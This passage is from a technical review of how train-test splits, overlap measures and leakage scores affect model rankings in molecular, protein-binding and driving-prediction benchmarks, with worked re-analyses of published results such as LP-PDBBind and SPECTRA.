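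FLARE and MVP have an advantage because they receive the correct molecular formula, which a chemist would usually have to estimate. Knowing the formula helps more on the MCES split than on the formula split. When Krzakala and colleagues removed all candidates with the wrong formula, the full version of MSAlign scored 2.2 points higher on the formula split and 6.9 points higher on the MCES split. But the formula can't be the whole explanation, because MIST also receives it and lost 25 points.

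JESTR, FLARE and MVP kept the largest shares of their scores. All three represent molecules with graph neural networks, and FLARE and MVP build on JESTR, so it is hard to tell which shared feature explains the result. FLARE and JESTR scored lower than their original papers report, possibly because of a fault in code they share.

The change in ranking matters less for anyone who can use the full version of MSAlign, with score fusion. It beat every other model on both splits even without the formula, scoring 58.2% on the formula split and 30.8% on the MCES split.

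### Reversals in predicting drug interactions

*A Description-Derived Drug-Drug Interaction Benchmark Reveals Split-Dependent Molecular Representation Rankings* (Gil-Sorribes, Filella-Merce and Molina, 2026) reports a similar reversal with 1,392,791 pairs of drugs. The task is to predict which of six types of interaction a pair has. The paper compares four representations of the drugs: an ordinary fingerprint, two language models trained on SMILES strings, and a graph neural network. The scores are macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the six types.

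| Representation | Random pairs | One new drug | Two new drugs | New scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 0.899 | 0.631 | 0.412 | 0.287 |
| MoLFormer | 0.876 | 0.632 | 0.420 | 0.308 |
| ChemBERTa | 0.866 | 0.623 | 0.398 | 0.299 |
| Graph network | 0.856 | 0.635 | 0.432 | 0.324 |

The fingerprint is best and the graph network worst on the random split of pairs, but the graph network is best on every other split. In the random split, 4,169 of the 4,207 test drugs also occur in training. A model can therefore do well by identifying a drug and predicting its usual interactions, and a detailed fingerprint is well suited to that.

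The graph network leads the fingerprint by only 0.004 with one new drug, but by 0.037 with new scaffolds. The confidence intervals that Gil-Sorribes and colleagues give for some of the differences cover only the variation between five training seeds on a single split of each kind. The lead could also come from pretraining, in which the graph network learned from a large collection of laboratory tests. If those tests included the held-out drugs, the drugs were not entirely new to it.

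Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared ten methods for predicting the interactions of new drugs. When they split the drugs at random, the best method was EmerGNN, a graph neural network that uses data on how drugs, genes and diseases are connected. TextDDI and DDI-GPT, which use language models to process descriptions of the drugs, did best when similar drugs were kept on the same side of the split. These two methods may really be better at handling unfamiliar drugs, but their language models' pretraining data could also have included information about the supposedly new drugs.

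### New drugs, new proteins or both

In *Beyond Random Splits*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best model depends on the split. They collected 718,800 measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, covering 273,528 drugs and 3,704 proteins. Their 12 models combine four ways of representing the drug with three ways of using ESM-2, a pretrained protein language model.

They compared four splits. Two hold out drugs, one by scaffold and the other by clusters of similar fingerprints. The third holds out clusters of similar proteins, and the fourth holds out both drugs and proteins. The similarities in the table are medians of each test drug's or protein's similarity to its nearest match in the training set, using Tanimoto similarity for drugs and the Jaccard similarity of three-letter runs for proteins. The errors are root mean squared errors averaged over the 12 models,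 on a logarithmic scale where an error of 1 means a factor of ten in binding strength.

| Held out | Drug similarity | Protein similarity | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds | 0.719 | 1.00 | 0.950 | 0.986 |
| Fingerprint clusters | 0.676 | 1.00 | 0.945 | 0.946 |
| Protein clusters | 1.00 | 0.139 | 1.299 | 1.354 |
| Drugs and proteins | 0.619 | 0.142 | 1.321 | 1.368 |

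Testing on new proteins raised the error far more than testing on new drugs, and making both new added little further error. But the models' rankings differ greatly between the split where only the proteins are new and the split where both are.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. If $C$ pairs of models have the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs have opposite orders, then

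$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Each row compares the model ranking under one split with the ranking under the scaffold split. Tau is calculated over the 66 pairs that the twelve models form, and is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Chung and colleagues calculated tau from the validation errors. The last column shows the same calculation with their test errors.

| Held out | Pairs reversed in validation | Tau, validation | Tau, test |
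|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint clusters | 7 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Protein clusters | 20 | 0.39 | −0.03 |
| Drugs and proteins | 51 | −0.55 | −0.48 |

The two ways of holding out drugs rank the models in much the same order, so it hardly matters which one a researcher uses to choose a model. Holding out both drugs and proteins nearly reverses the ranking, on both the validation and test sets. One model, which represents the drug as a fingerprint, was the best of the 12 on the scaffold split and the worst when both the drugs and the proteins were new. Another, which represents the drug as a graph, went from second worst to best.

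The ranking for new proteins is much less certain. On that split, 29 of the 66 pairs of models change order between validation and test, so tau is only 0.12. A different set of held-out proteins might therefore favour different models, and the low agreement with the scaffold split could be largely noise. The ranking is more reliable when both drugs and proteins are new, with a tau of 0.79 between validation and test.

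Chung and colleagues also resampled whole groups to compare the fingerprint model with the graph model. When both the drug and the protein were new, the graph model's test error was lower by 0.206, with a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.385. The advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

### Does a good familiar score predict a good unfamiliar one?

If models ranked the same on familiar and unfamiliar data, a random split would be enough to choose a model for unfamiliar data. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* correlates its models' AUCs on the two kinds of data. The correlation was 0.93 to 0.94 for scaffold splits, 0.40 to 0.60 for splits by k-means clustering, and 0.16 to 0.26 for Lo-Hi. The researchers conclude that familiar scores are a good guide to choosing a model when the test molecules are close to the training data, but a poor one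 when they are far from it.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the correlations combine all eight datasets. Some datasets are much easier than others, and this can hide the order of the models. Suppose two models have these AUCs:

| | Hard dataset, familiar | Hard dataset, unfamiliar | Easy dataset, familiar | Easy dataset, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
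| Model B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Model B is always better on familiar molecules and model A on unfamiliar ones, but the correlation between familiar and unfamiliar scores is 0.98.

Something similar happens in the study. If we replace each model's score with the average for that dataset, the correlations are almost the same as the published ones, at 0.99 for scaffold splits and 0.22 for Lo-Hi. These averages contain no information about which model is better, so the published correlations mostly show whether a dataset that is easy on familiar molecules is also easy on unfamiliar ones.

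Scores within a single dataset are more informative. On a dataset of molecules that may block hERG, a channel in heart cells, three classical methods, including random forests, had an average AUC of 0.91 on familiar molecules, against 0.88 for graph neural networks. The classical methods were still ahead with the scaffold split, by 0.86 to 0.84, but the graph networks led by 0.70 to 0.66 on the unfamiliar molecules of the UMAP split. On the HIV data, the classical methods' lead grew from 0.02 to 0.09 with Lo-Hi, so graph networks' scores don't always fall less.

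*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* avoids the problem by ranking its networks within each dataset. Their rankings carried over less well to new drugs than to new scaffolds, with a rank correlation of only 0.19 in a task on how cancer cells respond to treatment. *Assessing the Generalizability of Machine Learning and Physics-Based Methods with DNA-Encoded Libraries* reports a similar result from BELKA, a competition to predict which molecules bind to each of three proteins. Models that scored better on new combinations of familiar building blocks did not always score better on molecules made from new building blocks.

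### Smaller training sets

A score can fall on a stricter split because the test examples are less familiar, but also because many strict splits leave less data for training. *Graph Label Alignment* used the simplest control for this, a random split with training and test sets the same sizes as those in the scaffold split. The graph network still scored lower with the scaffold split on five of the six datasets, so the amount of data does not explain those drops.

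When a split discards data, researchers can also shrink the comparison split's training set to match. Holding out both drugs and proteins left Chung and colleagues with about 352,000 training pairs, compared with 511,000 for the split by protein. They therefore trained the fingerprint model and the graph model on five random subsets of 352,000 pairs from the split by protein. The table shows the validation errors, with the first and last rows averaged over three seeds.

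| Training data | Fingerprint model | Graph model | Lead of the fingerprint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by protein, 511,000 pairs | 1.254 | 1.330 | 0.075 |
| Split by protein, 352,000 pairs | 1.280 | 1.292 | 0.011 |
| Split by drug and protein, 352,000 pairs | 1.365 | 1.320 | −0.045 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that the smaller training set does not explain the reversal, because the fingerprint model stays slightly ahead until the drugs are new as well. But the smaller training set may explain about half of the change, since the lead shrinks by 0.064 in the first step and by 0.056 in the second. This estimate is rough because the errors have standard deviations of about 0.015 to 0.04 between runs.

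### A different mix of labels

Strict splits often change the share of positive examples. In the frontier split, 86.0% of the training molecules in the brain task were positive, but only 48.1% of the test molecules were. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* limits this effect by generating up to 100 candidate splits of each kind and keeping those with a similar share of active molecules in the training and test sets. This doesn't work for Lo-Hi and other procedures that always return the same split.

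Another control is a score that doesn't depend on the label mix, such as AUC. Zheng and colleagues reweighted the classes in the brain task to check whether the label mix had caused the low AUC, and it stayed at 0.409. Reweighting whole classes can't change an AUC, so the check adds no evidence. It also can't rule out that the frontier split selected unusual positives and negatives.

AUPRC does depend on the mix, because a random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the share $p$ of positive examples. Dividing the error by the error of a random ranking corrects for this:

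$$e=\frac{1-\text{AUPRC}}{1-p}$$

In the CYP2D6 task, this correction reduced the rise in error on the frontier split from 43.5% to 31.3%. A little over a quarter of the apparent rise therefore came from having fewer positive examples.

### Test examples that are harder for any model

A large molecule or a blurred photograph may be difficult even for a model that has seen many similar examples. *WILDS* (2020), the paper that introduced the collection of domain splits, describes three comparisons, two of which use a second model trained on data like the test set:

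- **Train-to-train** scores the ordinary model on new examples from its own training distribution. It needs no extra data but doesn't show whether the test examples are harder.
- **Test-to-test** trains and tests a second model on the test distribution. This controls for difficulty but needs many labelled examples from that distribution.
- **Mixed-to-test** trains the second model on a mixture of both distributions, so it needs fewer of these examples.

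Suppose the ordinary model scores 90% on familiar examples and 70% on the test set, and a model trained on a mixture scores 78% on the same test set. The fall of 20 points then has two parts:

$$90-70=\underbrace{(90-78)}_{\text{harder examples}}+\underbrace{(78-70)}_{\text{unfamiliar examples}}$$

Better training data could recover at least 8 points. The extra difficulty accounts for at most the other 12, because training on more data from the test distribution might raise the score further.

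Both models should be trained on the same number of examples, and the mixture must not contain the test examples or their near-duplicates. If the test set comes from a new hospital, for example, the extra training patients should come from that hospital but must not be in the test set.

Training a second model matters less when researchers randomly assign many similar domains to training and test. *WILDS* uses the train-to-train comparison for photographs from many wildlife cameras, because there is no reason to expect the test cameras to be harder on average. But when a split deliberately tests on molecules unlike those in training, the test molecules may be harder. None of the molecular studies above trained a model on data like the test set, so it is unclear how much of each drop in performance came from harder molecules.

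### Models that barely beat a constant

On a very hard split, a change in model ranking can mean that none of the models is useful. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* describes a protein task on which some networks had collapsed and gave almost the same prediction for every variant. They did badly in validation but well on the test set, where cautious predictions had lower errors, and the rank correlation between validation and test losses was −0.75. After the researchers removed the collapsed networks, the correlation was 0.01. In 18 of 20 repetitions, none of the remaining networks had a lower error than always predicting the average training label.

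A constant prediction is therefore a useful baseline for any comparison on a strict split. In the drug-target data, the labels have a standard deviation of 1.52, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.52 if the test labels vary as much as the rest. When both the drug and the protein were new, the 12 models had test errors between 1.29 and 1.49. The fingerprint model, which was best on new scaffolds, was barely better than a constant, and even the best model was only modestly better.

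## Comparing results obtained on different splits

Suppose one paper reports 85% accuracy for its model and another reports 78% for a different model on the same dataset, but with a different split. The second model could still be better, because its split may have been harder. The best way to find out is to run both models on both splits. When that isn't possible, a reader can at least measure how strict each split is.

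Model scores are a poor measure of how strict a split is. Reimer and colleagues point out that using them is circular, because a model that generalised perfectly would do well on every split, so every split would look easy. Measures of overlap and shift avoid this problem because they depend only on the data.

### When two splits can share a scale

Two measurements are comparable only if they use the same similarity function or encoder. MassSpecGym's MCES split had a normalised shift of 15.9 with one pair of encoders and 9.1 with another.

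The formula for overlap also has to match, and papers can use the same name for different formulas. *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines cross-split overlap as the share of test examples that have a similar example in the training set. Reimer and colleagues use the same term for the average similarity over all pairs of training and test molecules, which stayed below about 0.2 in their random, scaffold and UMAP splits. The same split could have an overlap of 95% by the first definition and 0.1 by the second.

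Nearest-training similarity, the leakage score and the normalised shift all depend on set sizes. If the sizes differ between splits, the reader needs a correction, such as dividing the leakage score by its random baseline or drawing equally large subsamples.

Finally, both measurements must count the same unit. Suppose a test set has ten molecules. Nine have one spectrum each and no close training neighbour, and the tenth has 11 spectra and a close neighbour. The overlap is 10% of the molecules but 55% of the spectra. The two units could be confused in MassSpecGym, because Bushuiev and colleagues split about 29,000 molecules, while the models' scores are averages over spectra.

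Meeting these conditions makes the measurements comparable, but it doesn't convert a score on one split into a score on another. It helps more to compare each score with that of a simple model tested in both papers. If a random forest scores 80% on the first split and 60% on the second, a model that scores 85% on the first beats it by 5 points, and a model that scores 78% on the second beats it by 18.

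### How SPECTRA works

Ektefaie and colleagues replace the single split with a series of splits whose overlap gradually falls. Their method, SPECTRA, has six steps:

1. Decide when two examples count as similar. For different proteins, the rule is a sequence identity above 30%. For variants of one protein, it is sharing at least one mutation.
2. Build a graph with an edge between every two similar examples.
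3. Put the examples in random order. Keep the first one and delete each of its neighbours with probability $p$, then do the same with the next example that remains, and so on to the end.
4. Split the surviving examples 80:20 at random.
5. Repeat this three times for each value of $p$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and train and test the model on every split.
6. Plot the score against $p$. The area under this curve summarises the model's performance.

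With $p=0$ nothing is deleted and the split is random. With $p=1$ no two surviving examples are similar, so the overlap is zero.

SPECTRA deletes more data than it needs to. In the five-molecule example from the section on similarity splits, the close pairs are A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E. With $p=1$, SPECTRA never keeps both molecules of a close pair, so it keeps at most three of the five (A, C and E) and sometimes only two. Lo-Hi deletes only C, because A and B can stay together on one side of the split.

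Reimer and colleagues applied SPECTRA to eight molecular datasets, and some of the datasets ran out of molecules before $p$ reached 1. The researchers call this shrinkage a considerable drawback. Scores fell as overlap decreased, but part of the drop may come from having fewer training examples. Random splits of the same reduced sizes would separate the two effects.

The area under the curve can also be high when a model fails on some splits. Ektefaie and colleagues tested models that predict from DNA whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the antibiotic rifampicin. Across the splits, logistic regression's AUC fell from above 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, but the area under the curve of these AUCs was still 0.86. A few common mutations cause most of the resistance, and the model had learned little else. Commercial tests based on such mutations later misclassified many patients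 in regions where other mutations are common. The right-hand end of the curve shows this weakness much better than the area does.

### Where published splits fall

Ektefaie and colleagues also measured the overlap in existing benchmarks and looked up which value of $p$ gives about the same overlap. These are some of their results:

| Task | Split or test set | Overlap | Matching $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
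| Recognising a protein's fold (TAPE) | Family | 97% | 0.025 |
| | Fold | 81% | 0.275 |
| | Superfamily | 71% | 0.475 |
| Predicting secondary structure (TAPE) | CB513 | 52% | 0.475 |
| Protein–ligand binding (PDBBind) | LP-PDBBind | 91% | 0.275 |
| | By date | 76% | 0.55 |
| | PoseBusters | 70% | 0.575 |

TAPE is a collection of protein tasks. Its family test set contains proteins from families that also occur in training, while its superfamily test set contains proteins from new families within known superfamilies. Two kinds of neural network were half as accurate on the superfamily set as on the family set.

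The drop in overlap from 97% to 71% can't fully explain this. Even if the networks misclassified every protein without a similar training protein, accuracy would fall by only about a quarter, since 0.71/0.97 = 0.73. The matches in the superfamily set are probably much weaker than those in the family set, but the overlap figure counts all matches above 30% equally.

The fold test set contains new superfamilies, so it should be even less similar to the training data, yet its overlap is 81%. The low threshold of 30% may explain this. When Ektefaie and colleagues compared proteins with a large pretraining collection, they chose a threshold of 40%, two standard deviations above the average for random pairs. Some pairs just above 30% may therefore be unrelated.

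Another of their figures doesn't fit their definition. They report a 50% overlap for a random split of 14,483 variants of amyloid beta, a peptide involved in Alzheimer's disease. Amyloid beta has 42 amino acids, so only 42 × 19 = 798 substitutions are possible, and most of them must occur in many variants. In a random 80:20 split, at least 94% of the test variants should share a mutation with a training variant. The published percentages are best used only for rough comparisons within one dataset.

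Areas under the curve are even harder to compare between datasets, although Ektefaie and colleagues propose them for comparing models across tasks. The curve's horizontal axis is $p$, and the same $p$ can correspond to different overlaps in different datasets. At $p=0.475$, the overlap is 71% in one TAPE task and 52% in another.

### Objections to SPECTRA

Fernández-Díaz and colleagues, who developed AU-GOOD, criticise SPECTRA on three points:

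- It fixes one arbitrary similarity threshold and varies the share of test examples above it. AU-GOOD instead allows no test example above the threshold and varies the threshold itself.
- It assumes that the chosen similarity function captures what matters for the task.
- It doesn't estimate performance on particular deployment data.

The results on TAPE support the objection to the fixed threshold. But SPECTRA can still make a split when nearly all the data form one connected component, because it deletes examples. AU-GOOD's own method, CCPart, keeps all the data, so it could not produce a usable split in that case.

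The criticism of the similarity function is only partly fair. SPECTRA does have a check, which is to look for scores that vary widely at the same $p$ or improve as overlap falls. AU-GOOD has a better one, which is to test whether scores rise with the threshold. The rank correlation between scores and threshold was 0.94 for a dataset on acute toxicity but only 0.13 for one on passage through an artificial membrane.

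This check did find variation in the rifampicin data, where the AUC of a convolutional network had a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.10 between splits at high values of $p$. Most resistance mutations lie in one short stretch of a gene, and the network tended to do worse when the training and test mutations covered different parts of that stretch. The protein language model ESM2, which reads much longer stretches at once, was unaffected. So two splits with the same overlap can differ in difficulty, and by more for some models than for others.

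The lack of deployment data is the easiest problem to fix. A laboratory can compute what share of its own examples have a similar training example, then look up the model's score at that overlap, provided authors publish the overlap of every split along with $p$.

Fernández-Díaz and colleagues also note that neither their own study nor those on SPECTRA and MOOD checked the method against a known true performance.

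### Leakage scores of published splits

In *Addendum*, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026) used their scaled leakage score to compare DataSAIL's splits with the splits provided by each dataset's creators. For datasets of pairs, the table shows the DataSAIL split that separates both members of each pair.

| Dataset | Published split | Its score | DataSAIL's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSolv | Random | 0.323 | 0.141 |
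| Tox21 | Random | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| HIV | Scaffold | 0.331 | 0.307 |
| Blood-brain barrier | Scaffold | 0.337 | 0.287 |
| LP-PDBBind | Its own | 0.448 | 0.428 |
| PLINDER (proteins and ligands) | PL50 | 0.068 | 0.025 |
| PINDER (pairs of proteins) | Its own | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Human protein interactions | "Gold standard" | 0.364 | 0.047 |

The first four datasets are from MoleculeNet, a popular collection of molecular benchmarks. Its 14 recommended splits score between 0.31 and 0.35, close to the 0.34 expected for a random 80:10:10 split, and the scaffold splits score no lower than the random ones. (The addendum's text and table disagree about whether BACE or MUV has the third scaffold split, but both score about 0.33.)

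Scaffold splits may still be useful even if they barely reduce the total similarity between training and test molecules, because keeping close relatives together has little effect on that total in a large dataset. Even DataSAIL, which minimises the total, lowers it by only 7% on HIV, compared with 56% on the much smaller FreeSolv.

PLINDER made PL50 by comparing proteins, binding pockets, ligands and the contacts between protein and ligand. DataSAIL's lower score doesn't show that its split is better on all four, because the score doesn't cover them all. The addendum also doesn't give the number of pairs that each split discards. A user might prefer a split with a score of 0.068 if it kept twice as much data.

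DataSAIL scored worse than PINDER's own split, although both scores are very low. Its largest advantage was on the "gold standard" dataset, whose creators had divided the human proteins into three dissimilar parts and enforced a limit of 40% sequence similarity. A dataset can therefore meet a strict limit on the similarity of its closest pairs and still have a high total. The addendum doesn't give the sizes of the three sets, so it's unclear how far 0.364 lies below the random baseline.

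### Why two measures disagree about LP-PDBBind

PDBBind contains about 20,000 structures, each of a protein bound to a small molecule (its ligand), with measured binding strengths. Li, Guan and colleagues (2023) report in *Leak Proof PDBBind* that most structures in the usual test set have a protein or ligand that also occurs in the training data, so they made a new split, LP-PDBBind. No validation or test protein may be more than 50% identical to a training protein, and no validation or test ligand may have a fingerprint similarity above 0.99 to a training ligand. They set such a loose ligand limit because they wanted models to learn from how the same kind of ligand can bind differently to different proteins.

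LP-PDBBind has an overlap of 91% by SPECTRA's measure, more than the 76% of a simple date split, but it does fairly well by the leakage score. The random baseline for this score is about 0.54 when the three sets hold 61%, 13% and 26% of the data. LP-PDBBind scores 0.448, which is 17% below the baseline, and DataSAIL scores 0.428, which is 21% below. Without the correction for set sizes, LP-PDBBind would seem to leak more than MoleculeNet's random splits. However, the baseline is only approximate for data with two kinds of molecule, since DataSAIL's split by ligand alone scores 0.633.

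The two measures disagree for several reasons:

- **Different thresholds.** A test protein that is 40% identical to a training protein obeys LP-PDBBind's rule, but SPECTRA counts it as overlap.
- **Different alignments.** Li and colleagues aligned whole proteins. Ektefaie and colleagues used BLAST, which looks for matching stretches. Two proteins that share one similar section and differ elsewhere can have a low identity overall but a high one in BLAST.
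- **One neighbour or all pairs.** LP-PDBBind has 11,513 training complexes. If similar pairs were spread evenly, 1 similar pair in 4,800 would be enough to give 91% of the test complexes a similar training complex. Such rare pairs barely affect the leakage score.

The papers also used different versions of the data. Ektefaie and colleagues had 14,993 complexes, while the original DataSAIL study by Joeres and colleagues had 19,443.

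The threshold can also explain why a date split has less overlap. Suppose four test proteins in a date split have identities of 100%, 100%, 95% and 25% to their nearest training proteins, while four in LP-PDBBind have 45%, 42%, 38% and 35%. At a threshold of 30%, the overlap is 75% for the date split and 100% for LP-PDBBind, although only the date split contains near-copies. Li and colleagues plotted the similarity of test items to their nearest training items. In the date split, very similar proteins and ligands appear in both the training and test sets, while in LP-PDBBind no test protein has a similarity above 50%.

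They also tested whether their split gives a better estimate of how well models perform. They retrained four published models on LP-PDBBind's training set, then tested the original and retrained versions on its test set and on 115 newer complexes that obey the same similarity limits. The table gives root mean squared errors in kcal/mol.

| Model | Original, LP-PDBBind test | Retrained, LP-PDBBind test | Original, new complexes | Retrained, new complexes |
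|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDTA | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1.98 | 1.72 |
| IGN | 1.82 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| RF-Score | 1.89 | 2.10 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| AutoDock Vina | 2.85 | 2.56 | 3.31 | 2.10 |

The original DeepDTA looked best on the LP-PDBBind test set because its training data included some of that set's proteins and ligands, but it came third on the new complexes. The retrained version came third on both test sets, so the clean split ranked it correctly. Four models and 115 complexes are not much evidence, but they support using LP-PDBBind despite its 91% overlap. *HonestAffinity* (2026), a study of binding prediction, uses the split from *Leak Proof PDBBind* as its main benchmark and cites drops of 0.10 to 0.20 in the correlations of several published models.

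### Several splits of one driving dataset

Comparisons are easier when one team makes all the splits from the same data. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, did this for models that predict the movements of vehicles and other road users. They took about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and divided them 70:15:15 in four ways. One split is random. The other three hold out unusual scenes for testing:

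- scenes with the most background agents, meaning road users that don't affect the self-driving car's behaviour
- scenes with the highest scores for safety relevance, for example because other vehicles cross the car's path
- scenes with unusual road layouts, found by clustering the maps

The sets have the same sizes in every split, so the results need no correction for size. But the first test set also differs from the others because the researchers removed the background agents from its scenes.

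Which split is hardest depends on the measure. The average error in the final predicted position was higher in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones by 21% on the background-agent split, 11% on the safety split and 13% on the road-layout split. The rate of predicted collisions was 22% lower in unfamiliar scenes on the background-agent split but 26% higher on the safety split.

To combine such results, Navarro and colleagues compare each model's errors $e$ with those of a reference, on both familiar and unfamiliar scenes:

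$$r=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\sqrt{\frac{e^{\text{ref}}_{m,\text{familiar}}}{e_{m,\text{familiar}}}\cdot\frac{e^{\text{ref}}_{m,\text{unfamiliar}}}{e_{m,\text{unfamiliar}}}}$$

$M$ is a set of five error measures. For the quality score, the reference is a simple model that sees only the car's own path. For the stability score, it is the same model trained and tested on the random split. Higher is better for both. Averaging the published scores over the three shifted splits gives:

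| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Simple reference model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are largely opposite, with a Kendall's tau of −0.6. Navarro and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores measure complementary aspects of robustness.

However, the opposite rankings depend heavily on one result. The simple model's position error was about 10.6 metres on the random split, but on the road-layout split it was only 8.0 metres for familiar scenes and 7.7 for unfamiliar ones. Those scenes together make up the whole dataset, so dividing them differently can't make the average scene easier. Each model had only one training run per split, so the simple model was probably better trained on the road-layout split by chance. Without that split, the simple model drops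 from first to fourth in stability, and tau becomes +0.4. The better run also lowered every other model's quality score on that split.

A model can have a stability score above 1 even when its error rises under the shift. On the safety split, Wayformer's position error rose by 11%, from 2.11 to 2.36 metres, but its stability score was 1.03 because its error on the familiar scenes was lower than with the random split, which offset the rise. It is therefore better to publish the familiar and unfamiliar errors separately, as Navarro and colleagues also do.

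They also checked whether the test sets contain different scenes. The Jaccard similarity between two test sets was 8–9% in most cases, which they consider low. But two unrelated random samples, each containing 15% of the scenes, would have a similarity of 8%, so this shows only that the road-layout split is unrelated to the others. The background and safety test sets had a similarity of 1%, so they do contain different scenes.

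### What to report with a split

Most of these problems would be easier to resolve if papers described their splits more fully. *Drug Discovery under Covariate Shift with Domain-Informed Prior Distributions over Functions* (2023) is a useful early example. For several splits of the same molecules, including a random one, it reports both the label shift and the input shift, the latter measured by MMD with two kinds of fingerprint. But its measure of label shift is based on a p-value, so it grows with the size of the dataset. The share of each label in each set would be easier to compare.

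The table gives a short reporting list and fills it in for LP-PDBBind, using the main text of its paper.

| Item | What to report | LP-PDBBind |
|---|---|---|
| Split files | The set of every record, including deleted ones, and the set sizes | Public, with code; 11,513 training, 2,422 validation and 4,860 test complexes |
| Duplicate rule | What counts as a copy or close relative, and the similarity function | At most 50% protein identity and 0.99 ligand similarity to training |
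| Nearest-training similarities | The whole distribution, for each part of an example | Plotted for proteins, ligands and the contacts between them |
| Shift | The distance, the encoder and the sample size | **Missing** |
| Random baseline | The same measures for random splits of the same sizes | **Missing**; the paper compares with the original split and a date split |
| Label balance | The distribution of labels in each set | **Mostly missing**; the paper gives the range of the test labels |
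| Repeated splits | Scores on several splits, with their standard deviation | **Missing**; one split, with three training runs per model |

Because the split files are public, anyone could calculate the shift, the random baseline and the label balance without training a model. Repeated splits would take more work, since all the models must be retrained for each new split.
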